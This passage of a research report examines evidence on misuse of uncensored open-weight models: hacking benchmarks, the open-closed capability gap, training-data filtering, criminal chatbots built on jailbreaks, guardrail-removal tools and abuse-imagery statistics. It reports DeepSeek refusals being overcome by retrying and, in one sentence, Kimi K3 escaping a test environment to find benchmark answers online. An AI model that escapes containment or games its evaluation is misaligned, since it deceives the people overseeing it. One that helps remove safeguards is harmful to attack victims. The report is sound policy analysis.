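Kimi K3 did better at attacking a simulated company network, a task the institutes estimate would take a human expert about 20 hours. It completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models, and finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The simulation had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a real company's network should be harder to attack.

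The institutes tested the American models with their safeguards switched off, and the public versions give less help. For a criminal, a mediocre model that answers can be more useful than an excellent one that refuses. A weak model may also be useful alongside a stronger one. Sokhansanj cites researchers who produced ransomware by combining an uncensored model with a more capable one that still had its guardrails.

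The test of Kimi K3 is also a problem for the five-link story, because nobody had to unlock the model first. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another large open model, refused a few hacking tasks in the British institute's tests, but a few repeat attempts got past the refusals. If large open models already attempt such work in their released form, hobbyists' tools for removing guardrails add little to their danger.

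Unmodified models showed low compliance in the other studies, but the requests there were different. A phishing script aimed at elderly people has an obvious victim, while security professionals also find and exploit flaws in test systems. Unlocking probably matters most for requests with a plainly criminal purpose, and much less for technical work with legitimate uses.

### How far open models trail closed ones

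Researchers usually express the gap between open and closed models as the number of months between a closed model's release and the release of an open model that performs as well. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released about four months earlier, on 70 short hacking tasks. On longer simulated attacks, GLM-5.2 matched only Claude Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier. For most of 2025, open models were six to ten months behind.

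Other estimates are similar. The research group Epoch AI tracks models' hacking and general abilities and collects its results in *Open-weight models*. *How far behind are open models?* compares scores on 17 tests, nine public and eight private.

| Measure | How far open models trail |
|---|---|
| AISI, short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated network attacks | almost 7 months |
| Epoch AI, hacking (October 2026) | 6–7 months |
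| Epoch AI, general ability (May 2026) | 4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, public tests | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, private tests | 8–10 months |

The gap is nearly twice as large on private tests, perhaps because developers can train models on questions like those in public tests. Private tests are probably the better guide to how a model will do on a task it wasn't trained on, including a real attack.

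The number of months by which open models lag behind closed ones doesn't translate directly into a level of danger. In April 2026 two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had measured. The institute warns that its results don't predict a similar jump in open models around October, which a lag of about six months would imply.

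Open models show signs of approaching the dangerous capability that link 5 requires. When a browser's developers publish a security fix before users receive the update, the fix can reveal the flaw. In a report from late October, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn such fixes into working exploits for six releases of Firefox, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per exploit. An expert could presumably do the same, but few people are experts, so this comes close to meeting the requirement. However, the capability came from Z.ai, not from hobbyists.

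Open models also cost less to run. At the developers' advertised prices, one run of the simulated network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek was the weakest of the three at this task, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one attempt with Claude.

All of these open models are far too large for a home computer. Hobbyists' tools matter more for small models, and Epoch AI reported in August 2025 that models which fit on a consumer graphics card match the best models within a year. If that still holds, and applies to hacking, the best home models at the end of 2026 should be about as good as Claude Opus 4.5. That model got about as far through the simulated attack as GLM-5.2, which averaged 11 of the 32 steps. An unlocked model would then give a home user some real help with an attack, but would be far from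 able to carry one out automatically.

### Removing knowledge instead of adding refusals

Filtering dangerous material out of a model's training data limits what anyone gains by unlocking it, because restoring the missing knowledge is much harder than removing refusals. Casper and colleagues review several attempts from 2025. Filtering greatly reduced models' knowledge of topics related to biological weapons. O'Brien, who co-wrote the review, and others developed a filter that needed less than 1% of the computing power used to train the model, though it also threw out many harmless documents. Another attempt, on OpenAI's gpt-oss, didn't work, so the details of the method seem to matter.

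The results also depend on what developers filter. Removing a whole field of science or engineering seems to have a lasting effect, but removing a narrow topic or a tendency such as toxicity doesn't seem to. One likely reason is that a model can learn to be rude from a few examples but needs a large body of text to learn virology.

Hacking knowledge is harder to filter out of training data than virology because attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge, and both need to program. Moonshot still tried to filter it for Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026. The company removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training text and training environments but kept general programming, according to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), a Ukrainian report based on Reuters.

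*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the scores on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, filtered (released) | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, unfiltered | 90.5% |

Filtering doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the unfiltered version had improved on Kimi K3 by 57.2 points and the filtered one by 47.7, so filtering prevented only about a sixth of the improvement. The rest presumably came from better programming and reasoning, which Moonshot couldn't remove without ruining the model for its main customers. The filtered model scored 65.7% on a test of coding agents, within a point of Claude Opus 5.5, so its general programming ability seems largely intact.

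This was also a difficult test for filtering. Kimi K3.1 Pro is Kimi K3 with much more training on top, so it probably started with whatever hacking knowledge Kimi K3 had. A developer that filtered its training data from the beginning might get a larger effect.

Moonshot said it didn't want to publish weights that would extend what open models could already do. By its own figures it succeeded, since filtering lowered Kimi's score from above that of DeepSeek's model to below it. Anyone who wants the higher-scoring model can still download DeepSeek's. OpenRouter ranked V4.1-Flash among the top models for role-play in November, so one unmodified model may suit both a novelist and someone looking for software flaws.

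The 81% is for the model as Moonshot released it. Casper and colleagues argue that developers need to test what an open model can do after a hostile user has altered it, because some users will. By that standard, 90.5% is a better rough guide to the worst case for Kimi K3.1 Pro, since further training could restore some of the knowledge the filter left out. A filtered model with web access might not need retraining, because it might be able to look up the missing knowledge. Kimi K3 did something similar in August, when it escaped from a test environment and found a benchmark's answers online.

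### Whether filtering would spare adult fiction

A love scene doesn't require knowledge of pathogens or browser flaws, so filtering dangerous knowledge out of training data should leave a model's ability to write adult fiction mostly intact. The main risk is a crude filter that discards every document mentioning poison or explosives. This would also remove thrillers and detective stories, and the resulting model might write worse ones. Filtering out hacking knowledge would probably do more harm, because security professionals need some of it.

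Many developers already filter their training data, but often in almost the opposite way to what this argument recommends. They block websites with a lot of adult or toxic material, a practice that Casper and colleagues describe as common but not standardised. This removes text that role-players want but little specialised knowledge of chemistry or computer security. It also gives hobbyists a reason to fine-tune the model on explicit fiction, and they can reuse the data and tools for the next release.

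The scores Constantin reports for Kimi K3.1 Pro cover hacking, coding and factual accuracy, but not fiction. Moonshot trained versions with and without the filter, so it could easily test whether filtering affects fiction. It could ask both versions for the same stories, some romantic and some violent, and have readers choose between them without knowing which version wrote which.

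## Recorded misuse by criminals and extremists

Tests can show that an uncensored model will write malware when asked, but not that criminals use such models or gain anything from them. Link 5 therefore also needs records of real misuse. A good record would show that someone used an uncensored open model, that a closed model wouldn't have done the task, and that demand for restricted uses helped produce the model or tool, but few records even identify the model.

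### A role-play model in the criminal market of 2023

The most direct evidence linking role-play to crime is now three years old. In *Malla*, Lin, Liao and colleagues (2024) studied chatbots that people had set up to write malicious code, fake websites and phishing emails, which trick people into giving up passwords or money. They found 14 services for sale on underground markets and forums, and 198 free chatbots on Poe and FlowGPT, two ordinary sites where people can build a chatbot on top of an existing model. Zilong Lin also led the 2025 study that counted uncensored models.

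Two of the free chatbots wrote malicious code using Pygmalion-13B, a role-play model built by the 4chan users who had wanted a chatbot without filters. The other 196 ran on closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including 174 on GPT-3.5, and nearly all relied on jailbreak prompts. Both Pygmalion chatbots were on FlowGPT, where the makers of the other 71 malicious chatbots chose closed models.

The paid services also depended mostly on closed models. Of the seven services whose underlying model Lin and colleagues identified, six used OpenAI's models and one used an uncensored version of Meta's Llama 2. They call two of the OpenAI models, Davinci-002 and Davinci-003, "uncensored" because they answered malicious requests without a jailbreak, so the study's findings about uncensored models also cover closed ones.

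In January 2024 OpenAI withdrew both Davinci models, and the three services that used them stopped working. The service built on Llama 2 was still running in March. Open weights give criminals an advantage because no company can switch the model off.

The researchers sent the same malicious requests to each service and to Pygmalion. The table gives the share of replies that contained code that compiled, a readable phishing email or a fake web page that worked in a browser. Ranges show results from more than one test of the same model.

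| Model | Weights | Code that compiled | Readable phishing emails | Working fake pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pygmalion-13B | Open | 47% | 100% | 0% |
| Uncensored Llama 2 | Open | 17–21% | 87% | 0% |
| Davinci-002 | Closed | 52% | 100% | 13% |
| Davinci-003 | Closed | 57–65% | 87–93% | 20–33% |
| GPT-3.5 | Closed | 5–67% | 0–50% | 13–100% |

Pygmalion wrote usable code slightly less often than the Davinci models. It did better than two of the three GPT-3.5 services, apparently because their jailbreaks often failed. One of those two services produced code in only 14% of its replies. A criminal in 2023 would have done best with a good jailbreak for GPT-3.5, but a mediocre model that always answered was a reasonable substitute. The email and web page figures are rough because they come from about 15 replies per service.

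The services generated 50 programs meant to exploit two known flaws in one piece of software. Of these, 22 compiled, but none worked. The phishing emails were also unimpressive. In a survey of 83 people, participants recognised 78% of the AI-written phishing emails, compared with 69% of those from before GPT-3.5.

Lin and colleagues looked for the services' output in real attacks and found none. But they could detect only near copies of text they had generated themselves, so they would have missed almost all output from criminals who worded their requests differently.

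Three sellers, including WormGPT's, took the researchers' money and never gave them access. WormGPT took in $28,325 from 84 cryptocurrency payments in less than two months. People were evidently willing to pay for a criminal chatbot, but the payments don't show that they received one. The market for these chatbots was also very small compared with adult role-play, where Muah.AI alone had over 14,000 active users.

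These results are weak evidence of what criminals can do now. A criminal choosing an open model in 2026 has no reason to start with Pygmalion-13B, because general-purpose open models have become far better at programming.

### What people seek on forums and publish on GitHub

By 2025, people on underground forums were teaching one another to run open models. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin et al.) reports 32 listings about uncensored models on three such forums. The main uses were erotic role-play, malicious code and hacking. Experienced users gave newcomers detailed instructions and scripts for building their own alternatives to services like WormGPT.

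The listings show that people look for uncensored models for erotica and for malware in the same places. They don't show that demand for one use produced the models for the other. Someone on a crime forum may want erotic role-play for the same reasons as anyone else, and a listing is evidence only of interest, even when it mentions malware. Thirty-two listings are also too few to say much about how common either use is.

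The coaching probably matters more than the number of listings. In 2023 an unskilled criminal had to find a seller and risk getting nothing for the money. Someone who learns to run a free model at home doesn't need a seller, and leaves no payment or website for researchers to study.

More recently, a user on a cybercrime forum asked how to get around an AI model's guardrails to make scam calls, and another user recommended Philipp Emanuel Weidmann's program for removing them. The AI security company Alice found the exchange, as the American broadcaster NPR reported in *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026). Weidmann had earlier written samplers for software popular with role-players, so there is a loose link between role-play and fraud. But his stated reasons for making the program were political, and there is no record of whether the person who asked used it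 or of any victim.

Of the 1,643 applications on GitHub that use uncensored models, 10a Labs classed 411 (25%) as malicious by design and the other 1,232 as ambiguous. It had no category for harmless applications. The malicious category covered hacking, fraud and malware, but also content that specifically exploits the lack of guardrails. It could include adult fiction, depending on how strictly the classifier applied that last criterion.

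The other categories suggest that the definition was fairly broad. 10a Labs counted 257 cybersecurity tools, many of which may have lawful uses, and nine dedicated malware generators. At least 145 of the 411 were therefore something else, which could include general chatbots or adult applications.

As with its count of models, 10a Labs relied on an AI classifier that nobody checked. Suppose that the classifier was right about 90% of malicious applications and 90% of the others. If *x* is the true number of malicious applications, then

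0.9x + 0.1(1,643 − x) = 411,

which gives about 308 applications, or 19%. The true error rate is unknown, so 25% is only a rough estimate. It is also a share of published programs, most of which may have few users. The 1,643 applications have about seven stars each on average.

One GitHub user has published a hacking assistant with 201 stars and a malware generator with 25. Both run on one of Eric Hartford's Dolphin models. Hartford gave erotic role-play as one reason for making uncensored models, so this is probably the best current link between demand for adult content and an openly malicious tool. The link is still weak, because Hartford had other reasons too and a venture capital firm paid for the computing. The developer of the two tools didn't modify the model further and could probably have used many others instead.

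Some applications bring uncensored models to people who would never install one themselves. 10a Labs found 110 applications that mention the messaging app Telegram, where users can talk to a bot without any technical knowledge. These bots offer general chat and adult role-play as well as security tools, so the number doesn't measure criminal use.

### Cyberattacks in 2026

Official warnings became much more specific in November 2026, when Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published advice on AI-driven attacks in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026). Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the agency had seen a marked rise in such attacks since September. The agency attributed lower costs and greater speed largely to widely available hacking frameworks "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers",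 which sell unauthorised access to AI companies' models.

This is good evidence that some attackers use open models. The NCSC doesn't say how many do so, how many buy access to closed models from resellers, or whether anyone had removed the open models' guardrails. Large open models such as Kimi K3 have attempted hacking tasks in their released form, so attackers may not need to unlock them. The resellers' business also shows that closed models are good enough for some attackers, if they can get access.

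The frameworks connect a model to hacking software so that the model can carry out an attack with little human help. Their developers originally designed them for red teaming (authorised attacks that test a system's defences). Security testing is unrelated to adult fiction, but it is also a lawful use that mainstream services sometimes refuse, so demand for restricted uses in the broader sense may have contributed. Showing that it did would require evidence that refusals led the developers to build the frameworks or to support open models.

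The NCSC says the tools give a typical attacker no new capability, but it also credits them with "an uplift in capability". Both can be true if most of the gain is in speed and cost. An attacker could already look for a forgotten password key, but a framework can search exhaustively, quickly and cheaply. Link 5 requires help beyond what the user could do anyway, and a tool that lets an attacker search a thousand networks instead of ten meets that requirement.

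Attackers' gain is limited for now. The attacks are easy to detect, and ordinary security practice would prevent nearly all of those the NCSC has seen. The NCSC warns that future frameworks may be stealthier.

The framework now attracting the most attention was reportedly used in an October attack on the European Commission, and the FBI has warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups use it. Martin doesn't identify the model involved, so the attack can't be counted as misuse of an uncensored model, or even of an open one.

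All this evidence is very recent. Three weeks before the warning, Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts hadn't yet seen a rise in exploitation to match the large number of flaws AI was helping to uncover. The two reports may describe different things, since the November attacks used familiar weaknesses rather than newly discovered ones. The evidence may also have changed in those three weeks.

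### Child sexual abuse imagery

The strongest evidence that criminals prefer open models concerns child sexual abuse imagery. Producing this imagery is itself a serious crime, so a model that can generate it helps an offender even if it can do nothing else.

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organisation with legal permission to assess child sexual abuse material, publishes regular counts. According to its *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*, reports containing realistic AI-generated material rose from 193 in 2024 to 491 in 2025. The 2025 reports contained 8,029 criminal images and videos. Of these, 3,443 were videos, up from 13 in 2024.

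The increase continued in 2026. The IWF (2026) reported finding more AI-generated images in the first six months than in all of 2025. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) puts the totals at 6,310 and 4,512, so the monthly rate was about 2.8 times as high. These totals cover only still images. They also depend on where the IWF's analysts look and what the public reports, so they can't show exactly how fast production is growing. AI-generated material is still a small part of the abuse material the IWF handles.

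IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026) calls open models the "tool of choice" for offenders who generate child sexual abuse material, because the models run privately and without moderation. Some offender forums ban members who try to use online AI services, for fear that those services could identify offenders. A closed service would therefore be a poor substitute for these offenders even if its filters failed.

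Other people do try closed services. The *2025 impact report* from Thorn, an American child-protection organisation, says its partner AI companies blocked hundreds of thousands of attempts to generate harmful content. The companies reported this figure themselves, and it may include other kinds of content. Global Initiative's *Abuse at scale* says researchers and police have repeatedly shown that people can get past commercial safeguards, but it describes open models as the greater challenge.

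Open models' role in the growth of video is less clear. The IWF suggests that open video models released in 2025 may have contributed, and its analysts saw offenders start using them immediately. But it doesn't record whether individuals moved from images to video, and it doesn't break down its published totals by model.

The role of lawful demand for adult content is also uncertain. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff, 2025) describes the arrival of open image models in 2021–2022 as a "significant step-change" in misuse. Stable Diffusion was the best known of these models, and the IWF says LoRA is driving the spread of abuse imagery. Neither Stable Diffusion nor LoRA depended on adult demand for its existence. Hobbyists who wanted lawful adult pictures later made many image models better at drawing explicit scenes. Offenders could plausibly have benefited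 from that work, but the IWF's counts can't establish whether they did.

The IWF also found 202 specialised models on one dark web forum in December 2025, and thinks far more are in circulation than anyone can observe. Companies told Thorn they had removed hundreds of models built to create abuse imagery. Offenders want these models for a purpose no mainstream service could permit, so allowing lawful adult fiction would not reduce this demand.

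All such imagery is illegal in Britain however it is made, and InternetUA reports that adapting or sharing models to produce it is now illegal too. The United States has no federal law that specifically bans the models, but prosecutors can use abuse-material or obscenity laws to charge people who produce the imagery. One US district court, however, ruled that the Constitution may protect purely private possession. European Union lawmakers were still negotiating common rules in March 2026. Their proposal would criminalise making, possessing and distributing models designed for this purpose.

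### Extremists and weapons

The evidence about extremists is much weaker. NPR reports that the Counter Extremism Project, a nonprofit, found someone in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research the explosives needed to destroy Trump Tower. The claim doesn't include the model's name or evidence that its answer was correct, and it may be false, since people in such chat rooms have reasons to boast.

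A closed model might have worked just as well, since NPR also reports that people have used popular chatbots with guardrails to plan mass violence. The purpose of a general planning question, such as one about choosing a time and place, may not be clear enough to trigger a model's guardrails, in which case removing them would make little difference.

Samuel Hunter, a scientist at NCITE, an American counterterrorism research consortium, worries more about models encouraging violence than about the information they provide. Hunter describes altered models responding cheerfully to a plan to build a bomb, and fears the effect on someone with no other social contact. Testing whether the instructions a model gives would work would not detect this danger. It isn't limited to uncensored models, since some parents have accused mainstream chatbots of encouraging their children to harm themselves. Hunter's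 concern is reasonable, but it is based on how the models respond, not on a case in which one pushed somebody towards violence.

In April 2026, NCITE demonstrated altered models to members of the US House of Representatives. Afterwards Andy Ogles, a Republican member, said that people could use such software to "build weapons of mass destruction". Like the earlier compliance tests, the demonstration showed that the models would answer alarming requests. It was not evidence that anyone had built a weapon or could build one by following the answers.

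None of these studies, official warnings or news reports documents anyone using an uncensored open model to build a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon. They also document no completed bombing in which such a model helped. This is only modest evidence that the models are safe, because attacks with biological or chemical weapons are so rare that a few years without one would be likely even if the models made them somewhat easier.

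### Why misuse goes unrecorded

When someone misuses a model on their own computer, no company has a record of the prompts. The victim of a phishing email sees only the email, and an investigator who suspects that AI wrote it can rarely tell from the text which model was used. By contrast, companies that run closed models can search their own records for misuse, and researchers could read the model's name on the pages of Poe and FlowGPT.

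This difference can badly distort a comparison. If criminals misuse closed and open models 1,000 times each, but investigators trace 10% of the closed-model cases and only 1% of the open-model ones, the record will contain 100 closed-model cases and 10 open-model ones. The 196 closed-model chatbots in the *Malla* study are therefore good evidence of what people used on two public sites in 2023, but not of what criminals ran on their own computers.

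Abuse imagery is also easy to miss. Offenders keep models on offline devices and exchange them through encrypted networks, where the IWF can't see them. The rise in the 2026 counts could still be partly due to better searching, so the counts may understate the total and overstate its growth.

Some errors make misuse look more common than it is. Sellers exaggerate what their chatbots can do, or take the money and disappear, and forum users boast. Counts of "malicious" applications may include programs that nobody has used against a victim. A chatbot sold as uncensored may be a jailbroken closed model.

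Organisations could keep better records of misuse without monitoring everyone who runs a model at home. The IWF says AI-generated files sometimes contain details of the models and adapters that produced them. It could publish how often files include those details and which broad families of models appear, without naming any models that would help offenders. Police could do the same for computers they seize, and note whether each model was an original release, a general unlocked version or a derivative made for adult content. The NCSC could separate attacks that used open models from those that used resold access to closed ones.
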